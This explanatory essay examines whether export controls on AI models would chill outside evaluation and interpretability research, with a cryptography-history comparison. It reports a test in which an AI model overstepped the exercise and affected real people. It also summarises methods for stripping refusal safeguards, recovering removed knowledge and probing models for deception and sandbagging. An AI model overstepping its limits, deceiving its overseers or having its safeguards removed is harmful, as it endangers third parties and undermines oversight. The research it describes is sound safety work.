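# Would export controls on AI models chill independent evaluation and interpretability research?

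## What export controls are and how they could reach an AI model

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission before a listed technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. Governments apply these rules to weapons and to technology with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced computer chips and encryption software. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern technology with both uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

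Until recently, these rules affected artificial intelligence almost only through chips. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

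Like customers, researchers outside the AI companies had a stake in that order. Some do independent evaluation, which means testing a model's abilities, safeguards or behaviour without working for its developer. Much of this is red-teaming, or trying to make the system fail or misbehave. Others do interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings. All of them need some access to the model, and most want to publish their findings.

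Suppose an evaluation group in Boston has three members: a British tester who works from London, a Chinese doctoral student at a Boston university, and an American engineer. How an export control affects their work depends on what it covers and which of them handles the covered items.

### The legal terms

The EAR cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, with some exclusions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Exporters don't need permission just because an item is covered. That requirement comes mainly from the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Encryption software, for example, has the code 5D002. Covered items that fall under no entry are classified as EAR99.

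A licence is government permission for an export that would otherwise be unlawful. Since 19 November 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company has needed one to ship advanced AI chips to a Malaysian buyer. A licence exception is a standing permission for any exporter who meets set conditions. For instance, License Exception ENC often allows a maker of encryption software to sell it abroad without a licence for each sale.

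An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. Under section 734.13 of the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an entity not organised under US law. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as forms of release. If the engineer talks the student through a controlled chip design in the Boston office, she has exported it to China. The conversation would not be an export if the student held a green card. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, so a foreign person in the United States may receive a program even if its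 source code would need a licence.

Two exclusions keep a good deal of open science outside these controls. The published exclusion, in section 734.7, removes technology and software from the EAR once the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. An open-weight model, which anyone may download, is the obvious AI example, so the student may download it too. The exclusion also covers work on its way to publication, so the engineer may send a draft paper to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers if she intends to make the contents public. But the eCFR's *Published*, in its August 2026 text, keeps some encryption software under control after publication, along with files that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS has thus shown that it will make exceptions for published code that does something dangerous when run, and the exclusion's wording would not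 prevent it from adding another for model weights.

The fundamental research exclusion, in section 734.8, exempts technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics, as long as the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. If the group invents a new method for reading a model's internal activity and plans to publish it, the student can work on the method freely. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns its staff that the exclusion does not cover controlled material supplied for the research. If a company lends the group controlled weights for the experiment, the weights stay controlled even though the findings are exempt.

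The condition about restrictions matters because AI companies attach terms to access. A sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets without the researchers losing the exclusion. Berkeley Lab's *fundamental research exclusion exemption*, written for scientists at a US national laboratory, treats the exclusion as lost if the sponsor must approve publication, or if the researchers accept limits on the citizenship of team members. A company that offers its model only to US citizens, as a precaution, may therefore strip the group of the exclusion that let it discuss unpublished results with foreign colleagues. Results that researchers decide to withhold can also come under the EAR. If a red-teaming group publishes its findings but withholds a working attack, the exclusion no longer applies to the attack, and the group will need a licence to share it with the London tester if an entry on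 the control list covers it.

The last term is the "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, with no public rulemaking beforehand. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before Commerce used one on Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) explains that such letters are confidential, but Bloomberg published the one to Anthropic within days. In the version of the power that covers foreign-made items, a senior official may give notice orally and follow up in writing within two working days.

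BIS amended several parts of the EAR on 19 November 2026, including the part that contains the deemed export rule and the two exclusions. Its summary of the changes covers chips, data centres and the repeal of an earlier AI rule, but lists no change to the deemed export rule or either exclusion.

### Weights, outputs and remote use

An export control on an AI model could apply to the model's weights, its outputs, or any remote use of the running model. Rozenshtein distinguishes these in analysing the June order, and which of them a control covers largely determines which researchers it affects.

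Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, change it and examine its internal workings. Weights are the easiest target for export law because they are a file that one person can hand to another, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release of technology. BIS added weights to the control list as ECCN 4E091 in a January 2025 rule that it never enforced. It deleted that entry in its November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

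If such a control came back, its effect on each member of the Boston group would depend on their nationality and location. The engineer could receive unpublished weights from a US company, because a transfer between two US persons inside the country is not an export. Sending a copy to the tester in London would be an export to Britain, and so would flying there with the file on a laptop, unless the engineer had encrypted it to the EAR's standard. Letting the student open the file in Boston would be a deemed export to China. Giving the student a password to the server would need the same permission if the engineer knew that it would give access to the weights. Whether any of these steps required a licence would depend on which countries the control named, so the student might need one even if the tester did not.

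A control on model weights would burden interpretability research, evaluations that retrain a model to see what it can be made to do, and AI companies' foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that those staff may include the people best placed to fix whatever worries the government. Researchers who only send questions to a model would be unaffected, since the weights never leave the company's servers.

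A control on outputs would work differently. The EAR define technology as information necessary for the development or use of certain items, and Rozenshtein argues that some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for controlled hacking software, could meet that definition. The Harvard Law Review is more doubtful, arguing that an answer a model has not yet given is at most potential access to technology, which BIS does not treat as a release.

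On Rozenshtein's reading, the company would export technology whenever the model gave such an answer to the tester or the student. The engineer could lawfully receive it, but she would run into difficulty if she wanted to show the transcript to her two colleagues so that they could check it. All three could still ask the model ordinary questions. An output control therefore most affects red-teaming for dangerous abilities, where the tester is trying to obtain the forbidden answer, and hardly affects a study of, say, whether a model flatters its users.

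Remote use is the broadest thing a control could cover. Most people use a leading commercial model by sending text over the internet to the developer's servers and reading the reply. A control on remote use requires the company to get a licence before it serves any foreign person, however harmless the question. The tester and the student would lose access to the model, while the engineer would keep it. She could run the group's tests alone, but without her colleagues' skills or anyone able to repeat her work.

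According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS held for years that remote use of software on a US server was not an export if the user received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Whether the June 2026 order could still cover remote use is legally disputed. The November rule narrows BIS's earlier position for data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It concerns rented computing power, which is rather different from a researcher querying someone else's model.

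### How a control can reduce research

A direct prohibition makes a piece of work unlawful unless the researcher, or the company that supplies the model, has a licence. A chilling effect occurs when people give up, delay or keep quiet about lawful work because they fear the legal risk or cannot judge it. If BIS keeps the weights of a powerful model from the student, the government has decided to accept the loss to research for the sake of security. But if the student abandons a project that no rule forbids, the loss to research is just as great, with no obvious gain in security.

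The simplest way a control can reduce research is by prohibiting it. If the student is not allowed to open the weights without a licence and BIS refuses one, the interpretability project either stops or continues without the student. Outsiders can see this effect because there is a rule and usually a refusal.

Delay can damage research even when the work is eventually allowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives itself 14 days to tell an applicant how it classifies an item and 30 days to issue an advisory opinion. If the work needs a licence, the application takes further time. These periods are short by the standards of academic publishing but long for somebody testing a model before its launch. If the company gives outsiders two weeks for testing, an opinion that arrives after four is of no use for that model. Only some of this delay is a chilling effect. Waiting for a licence that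 the law requires is a direct effect of the control, whereas the chilling effect is the delay to lawful work while researchers find out that they didn't need a licence.

Over-compliance occurs when the company that holds a model keeps out more people than the law requires, either because it fears a penalty or because it cannot tell whom the law covers. The June order named foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The American engineer, whom the order did not cover, would have lost access at the same time as the student. Outside researchers are more exposed to this than most users because they rely on a company's willingness to let them in, and a company loses little revenue by turning away an unpaid tester. A researcher shut out this way may be willing to go ahead but have nobody to appeal to, because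 the law never barred the work.

Self-censorship is the researcher's own decision. For example, an interpretability project may need only a record of the model's internal activity, not the weights. A careful university lawyer could conclude either that this record reveals controlled technology or that it doesn't, and a student who could lose a visa may choose another topic rather than become a test case. A confidential letter makes the judgement harder, because the people who must guess what it covers may never have read it. Self-censorship is also the hardest of the four to prove. No agency tracks papers that were never written, so the evidence tends to come from researchers' later accounts of their own choices, and those who speak up are often campaigning against the control.

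## What outside researchers need from AI companies and what they get

AI companies already limit access to their models, mostly for security and competitive reasons, and an export control can only remove access they have granted. With closed models, whose weights the company keeps to itself, outsiders can often only submit questions and read the answers, at the developer's discretion, and very few can examine the model's internals, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Most foreign researchers would therefore lose nothing they have today if a rule barred them from the weights of a leading closed model, but a rule against remote use would end almost all their access.

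### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how much of the model a tester can see. Black-box access shows only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of its internal numbers and some ability to retrain it, and white-box access covers the whole model. In practice, there are some levels in between.

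At the lowest level of access, researchers use the model as any customer does, by typing questions or sending them from a program through an application programming interface (API). The Boston group could measure how well the model writes code, look for prompts that get past its safeguards, or count how often it flatters its users. But they would be testing a finished product, whose filters and trained refusals hide what the model could do without them. Limits on the number of queries can also leave too few answers for reliable statistics. The tests start only after the company has decided the model is safe enough to sell and released it. If the company later replaces the model, nobody can repeat the experiment.

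Testers who can only ask a model questions can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some question once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asks it 1,000 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once (1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000), and no tester can try every question. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

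A company can also give testers a version of its model with the safeguards removed. It may turn off its classifiers, the separate programs that screen questions and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" model that was never trained to refuse. Some testers can also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They can then tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to do something. People who test models' hacking ability normally work without the cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

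The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards in 2026. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and left the internet connected, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The test taught AISI something important about the model, but it also showed that testing without safeguards can cause harm, even when a specialist government team runs the test.

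Fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on examples the researcher picks, helps settle whether a dangerous ability is gone or only hidden. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied the best available methods for removing hazardous knowledge to open-weight models and then tried to recover it. They used five attacks that work through the prompt and six that alter the model's activations or weights. Fine-tuning undid the removal within 16 training steps. A tester who could only send prompts would have had to report that she failed to extract the knowledge, which is a much weaker finding. Companies can offer fine-tuning through an API and keep the weights on their servers, but a tester looking for hidden abilities needs a version that does not filter her training examples.

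A further level of access lets researchers read the model's internal activity. The simplest readings are log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. A tester can use them to calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for the model to produce it. Testers can learn far more from activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Sharing either is risky for the company. For example, outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of the design, such as the model's size.

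A researcher who holds a model's weights can keep one version for years, change any part of it, and send an identical copy to a critic who doubts her result. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said in October 2026 that reproducing a test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The weights do not include the training data, the company's logs or the filters around the model in the finished product, so an auditor judging a company's safety practices needs those separately.

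Researchers can do white-box work without receiving a copy of the model's weights. A company can run their code on its own servers or bring them into its office, and Charnock and colleagues recommend both as ways to reduce the risk of theft. Either arrangement might also matter for export law, since a rule on weights would most affect copies that leave the company, although recorded activations might be controlled too.

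### Why interpretability needs the inside of the model

A language model computes its answer in layers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and at each one it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of 8,192 numbers, called activations. An interpretability project usually begins by running a model on chosen texts and saving the activations at one or more layers. No customer of a closed model can save its activations.

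One tool for finding information in the saved activations is a probe, a simple classifier. For example, to test whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones, the researcher labels a few hundred statements and takes the activation list x for each. The researcher then fits a second list w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for false statements and low for true ones. If the probe also works on statements that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain that information in a simple form. Because a probe needs labels, researchers can use it to find only information they thought to look for.

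A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that converts each list of activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then approximately reconstructs x from f. Training needs no labels and, in the standard version, minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance. Many of the entries track something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic. Training a good sparse autoencoder can take activations from billions of words.

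Probes and autoencoders only establish correlations, and a model may carry information that it never uses. To test for a cause, the researcher changes an activation in the middle of the computation, for instance by replacing x with x + αv, where v is the direction under study and α sets the strength. The remaining layers then run, and the researcher compares the new answer with the old one. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing one direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers could not have discovered this by reading the models' answers. The same method can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model at little expense, so people who want to control weights can also cite the paper.

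Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, used Llama 3.3 70B for a study that it could not have run on a closed model from outside. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple material, such as pairs of instructions to be honest or to lie, then tested them on harder cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. Depending on the dataset, the probe scored a deceptive response higher than an honest one between 96 and 99.9 per cent of the time. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chats, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

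Apollo's team still judged the method too weak to be a robust defence. A 1 per cent false alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms in every million ordinary chats, and a model could behave differently outside these test scenarios. A result on Llama also may not hold for a stronger closed model. But Apollo needed no special arrangement with Meta for this work, and because Meta had published the weights, they fell under the EAR's exclusion for published material.

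Most outside interpretability work depends on open-weight models. Researchers use small, older ones such as GPT-2 and Pythia for detailed study, and the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families for larger experiments. The available tools also influence which models they choose. In 2024 Google DeepMind released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, so other groups didn't have to train their own. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The supply of research models therefore depends on Chinese as well as US policy, and China has drafted its own controls on open weights.

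Even a free model can be too big for a researcher to run. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes in its usual 16-bit form, far more than a single research computer can normally hold in its graphics memory. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University leads with money from the US National Science Foundation, runs large open models on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change, sends it to the service and gets the results back. This lets a doctoral student without a budget do white-box experiments on a very large model. But the service only works with open-weight models, so the student can't use it to study Claude's internals.

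### What the main evaluators get

Deeper access to closed models goes to a small number of organisations. Two are government bodies, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had tested its ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI also gave AISI helpful-only models and unreleased versions of its safeguards against biological misuse, neither of which ordinary customers get, and AISI sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in those safeguards.

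Testers often have very little time. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, whereas the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually run their existing tests but cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. Waiting for a single advisory opinion from BIS could take up all 20 business days.

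In June 2026, a US executive order also set up a voluntary preview that gives the US government access to certain models before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models qualify, and RUSI objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria. Despite its experience, AISI lost access in September 2026 after the US government asked companies to withhold models from British testers.

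METR, an American nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, has had the deepest access to AI companies of any private evaluator, though its access varies widely between projects. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR (2026) used an API to test the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. The tasks were too easy to measure the limits of the model's abilities. METR judged the advance to be roughly in line with the existing trend, partly because Anthropic shared a little private evidence, without which the public would have had a less certain answer.

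Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, as METR (2026) described in a progress report that June. In October, Anthropic went further: it brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

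These arrangements let a few people examine models far more closely than they could through any API. But if BIS controlled unpublished weights or the technology for making models, giving a foreign evaluator in the San Francisco office access to either would raise the same deemed export problem as giving a foreign employee access.

### What evaluators cannot show the public

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, with some passages removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that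 its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Somebody who read only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring. METR could correct that impression but could not share the examples, so readers have to choose between two organisations' judgements without seeing the material behind either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the company had blacked out one incident in full. METR's three reviewers themselves saw only the report, not the underlying records.

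Anthropic held the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check. Under newer terms announced in October, Anthropic has no veto, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides for itself what falls into them. METR may disclose that Anthropic has required redactions and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material.

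The newer terms are formally better, but one of the first projects under them made less of the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. By comparison, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, dealt with five redacted passages. Evaluators with deeper access see more that the company wants to keep secret, so better access can leave a larger share of the evidence unpublished.

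Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers this a poor foundation for safety standards, because the field has no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI and can't develop one from judgements outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, and that a trusted evaluator is the best substitute for publication. Both positions seem reasonable to a point. A company can redact the recipe for an attack with little loss to the public, but if it redacts a failure of monitoring, it removes the very thing an outsider would want to assess.

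The terms of access may also cause evaluators to lose the fundamental research exclusion, and without it they might need a licence to discuss some of their unpublished findings with a foreign colleague. As Berkeley Lab reads the rules, a company's veto over publication would probably have this effect. Redaction rights are harder to classify, because the exclusion allows a check for trade secrets, but a right to cut whatever might help an attacker goes further than that.

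### Company rules and the proposed safe harbour

Most researchers open an ordinary account rather than negotiate a contract. They accept terms of use that generally forbid customers to get around a model's safeguards, as red-teamers try to do. The company can close their accounts or, in principle, sue them, and some US lawyers worry that the federal law against computer hacking might apply too.

Anthropic does not offer its services in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China. An export control aimed at a laboratory in Beijing would therefore take away little that Anthropic had been willing to provide. A Chinese student in Boston is in a different position, because Anthropic's rule depends on the user's location and the organisation's ownership, while restrictions under the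 Export Administration Regulations (EAR) depend on the student's nationality.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) described how these terms discourage research. Midjourney had banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would produce close copies of stills from well-known films. The paper asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who did research in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such work. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

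Private companies caused this chilling effect years before the US government applied export controls to model access, which complicates the evidence on later controls. A researcher who drops a red-teaming project in 2026 may fear BIS, losing an account, or both, so a survey limited to export law would probably overstate the government's share of the effect.

A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) moved from protecting researchers to handling what they find. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for passing a report to every developer it affects. The shared system matters because one prompt often defeats several companies' models. It could also create an export problem, which was not the paper's subject, because it would routinely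 send unpublished attacks across borders.

Companies have adopted parts of this. After seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI widened its promise to security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's Code of Practice, agreeing not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt.

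Other programmes pay for findings and restrict what researchers may do with them. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that defeated all of ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. It selected participants from applicants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Confidentiality is sensible for a working attack on a biological safeguard, but it also gives the company control over what the public learns about the weakness. Anthropic and other companies have since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge helps organisations that companies select but does little for other researchers, such as a doctoral student with an ordinary account.

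A safe harbour binds only the company that grants it. Even if Anthropic promised not to sue the Boston engineer or close her account, she might still need a licence from BIS before showing a controlled result to her colleague in London. Anthropic could face penalties too, so it might limit the promise to US citizens.

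## Academic cryptographers and the NSA, 1977 to 1989

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on cryptography, the science of making codes. In the United States that meant the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Then banks and other businesses began to move money and records between computers, and university researchers began looking for ways to keep that traffic private. Between 1977 and 1989, researchers who wanted to publish their work faced arms export rules, patent secrecy, conditions on grants and, in one case, an employer who would not release a paper.

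Older codes use one secret key both to scramble a message and to unscramble it, so the two parties must share the key beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) compares it to a mailbox whose owner gives everyone the combination for putting letters in but keeps a second combination for taking them out.

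Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, soon found a practical version, known as RSA. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, n, along with another number, e. To send a message, written as a number m, the sender raises m to the power e, divides by n and sends the remainder, c. Somebody who knows p and q can work out a number d that reverses the process, so that raising c to the power d and dividing by n leaves the remainder m. With p = 3, q = 11, e = 3 and d = 7, n is 33 and the message 4 is sent as 31. Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves 4. Real keys use primes so large that nobody can feasibly recover them from n.

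A competent programmer could turn a published description of a code into a working version, so researchers could not publish the science without also releasing the technology. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would learn that their existing ones were weak. It also feared that academics might publish principles that American codes relied on.

### The Meyer letter

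In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society he belonged to. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University where Hellman's group would present more. Meyer warned that the IEEE and the authors might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting weapons. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that Meyer gave only a home address. *Science* reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

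His reading of the rules had some basis. The ITAR covered cryptographic devices and "technical data", which included any unclassified information that somebody could use to design or make such a device. Disclosing technical data to a foreigner at a symposium inside the United States counted as an export. A wilful violation could bring a $100,000 fine and two years in prison, according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984). The rules exempted published information, but a footnote made authors responsible for getting any government approval they needed to publish, so publishing a paper without that approval might itself be an offence.

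Hellman took the question to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz. Three days before the symposium, Schwartz advised him that he thought publication was lawful, but that Stanford could not serve a prison sentence on Hellman's behalf if a court disagreed, as recounted in a history of the dispute for Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). According to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Schwartz also considered it unconstitutional to apply the arms rules to this research.

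Hellman had meant his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig to present their own work. Schwartz advised against it. The students were not Stanford employees, so the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would harm a student more than a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to go ahead, but after talking to their families, they stood on the stage on 10 October while Hellman spoke for them. This was a mild form of self-censorship, in which the audience still heard all the research but the two students, who had the least protection, gave up the chance to present it.

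Hellman had tried to avoid the conflict. He told Schwartz that he had earlier asked NSA staff which areas of cryptography to stay out of, but they would not tell him, so even a researcher who wanted to cooperate could not find out how.

At MIT the same threat mainly caused a delay. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and the inventors offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, which drew 7,000 requests. By later accounts, MIT put off the mailing while it took legal advice, then sent the copies out. The magazine had already explained the method, so the delay could have kept little from a foreign government.

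In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the President's science adviser that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained scientists outside government from disclosing cryptographic ideas. The office thought a narrower system of prepublication review might be constitutional if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The opinion became public only at a House hearing in February 1980, so for nearly two years researchers worked under a threat that the government's own lawyers thought it could not constitutionally carry out. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, disagreed with the opinion and cited an appeals court ruling that had upheld the ITAR in a case about missile data.

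The State Department tried to clarify the rules that same month. In its newsletter, it exempted basic theory and stated that authors did not need approval to publish in the United States. But the rules still covered algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application", and researchers needed approval to disclose technical data to foreigners in a talk or an informal discussion. RSA is both number theory and an algorithm with an advanced application, so its inventors could have read the rules as either exempting or covering it. By September the department had issued no licence that year for cryptographic data. The House Committee on Government Operations called export controls a "vague but constant threat" to the field, and based that judgement more on the wording of the rules than on any known enforcement.

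### The secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai

Patent law gave the NSA a more direct power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency considers disclosure harmful to national security. Most of these orders cover work that the government or its contractors have already classified. In the 1979 fiscal year the office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 secrecy orders, of which only 43 were on applications without classification markings.

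George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on 21 April 1978. With help from a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant, he had designed a device to protect computers from intruders, and a university foundation had applied for the patent. The order forbade him to discuss the device's principles with anyone except federal agents, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reason or time limit and did not explain how to appeal.

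Davida told Congress that a university could not have complied properly with the order. Students waiting outside his office had overheard the phone call in which he learned of it. His department's secretary might have sent the technical report to anyone who asked. He still had to name the people he had sent it to, which would draw colleagues into the case, and he worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it himself.

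The university's chancellor protested, newspapers picked up the story, and Davida received notice on 15 June that the Patent Office had withdrawn the order. Bremer (1978) wrote in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* that the applicants had not used the formal procedure for challenging an order, and that the university's contacts seemed to have got the order lifted. Inman later explained that a middle-level employee had requested secrecy for material that was already published. An inventor without a university's support or press coverage might have waited much longer for anyone to notice the mistake.

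Carl Nicolai and his partners received their order at about the same time. They had invented a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio that, according to Time, cost about $100, far less than rival devices. They had turned down the NSA's offers of research contracts and then consulting work. This time Inman made the decision himself. The agency's reviewers disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and he chose to err on the side of security.

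Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978. The inventors had applied for their patent on 20 October 1977. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) points out that they would have lost their foreign patent rights if they had not received permission to file abroad within a year of applying. They received their US patent in February 1980.

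These orders were outright prohibitions, which lasted about eight weeks for Davida and just under six months for Nicolai. Both men could have avoided them by publishing instead of applying for a patent. Inman made this point about Davida, but the defence is weaker than it sounds, because the university would have taken the largest share of any profits and could have spent it on research. The publicity led the NSA to require a board of senior staff to approve each request for secrecy. By 1980 the agency had seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

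### Research grants

Most academic cryptographers depended on the NSF for money, and the NSA began taking an interest in those grants in 1975. That June, a researcher who also worked with the NSA told the foundation that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. Fred Weingarten, the NSF official responsible for the grants, stopped making new ones in the field until the foundation's lawyers replied six days later that they could find no such law. In 1977 two NSA officials visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency control over all cryptographic work. He agreed to send the NSA proposals for technical comment but refused to accept secret reviews.

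The arrangement delayed two grants in 1980. In August the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal, and he learned that the NSA wanted to fund them instead. He refused because he feared that the agency would later classify the work. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had judged that openly publishing the likely results of Adleman's and Rivest's proposals would seriously harm security. The NSF approved Adleman's grant in December, on the condition that he tell the foundation about any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided.

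MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant, and negotiations lasted until September 1981. Rivest had mistakenly applied for renewal a year early, so the delay probably harmed him less than the dates suggest. Pierce reports that another scientist turned down an NSF grant for fear of NSA control over the research. This is one of the few recorded cases in which a cryptographer gave something up out of fear rather than under an order.

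### Voluntary review before publication

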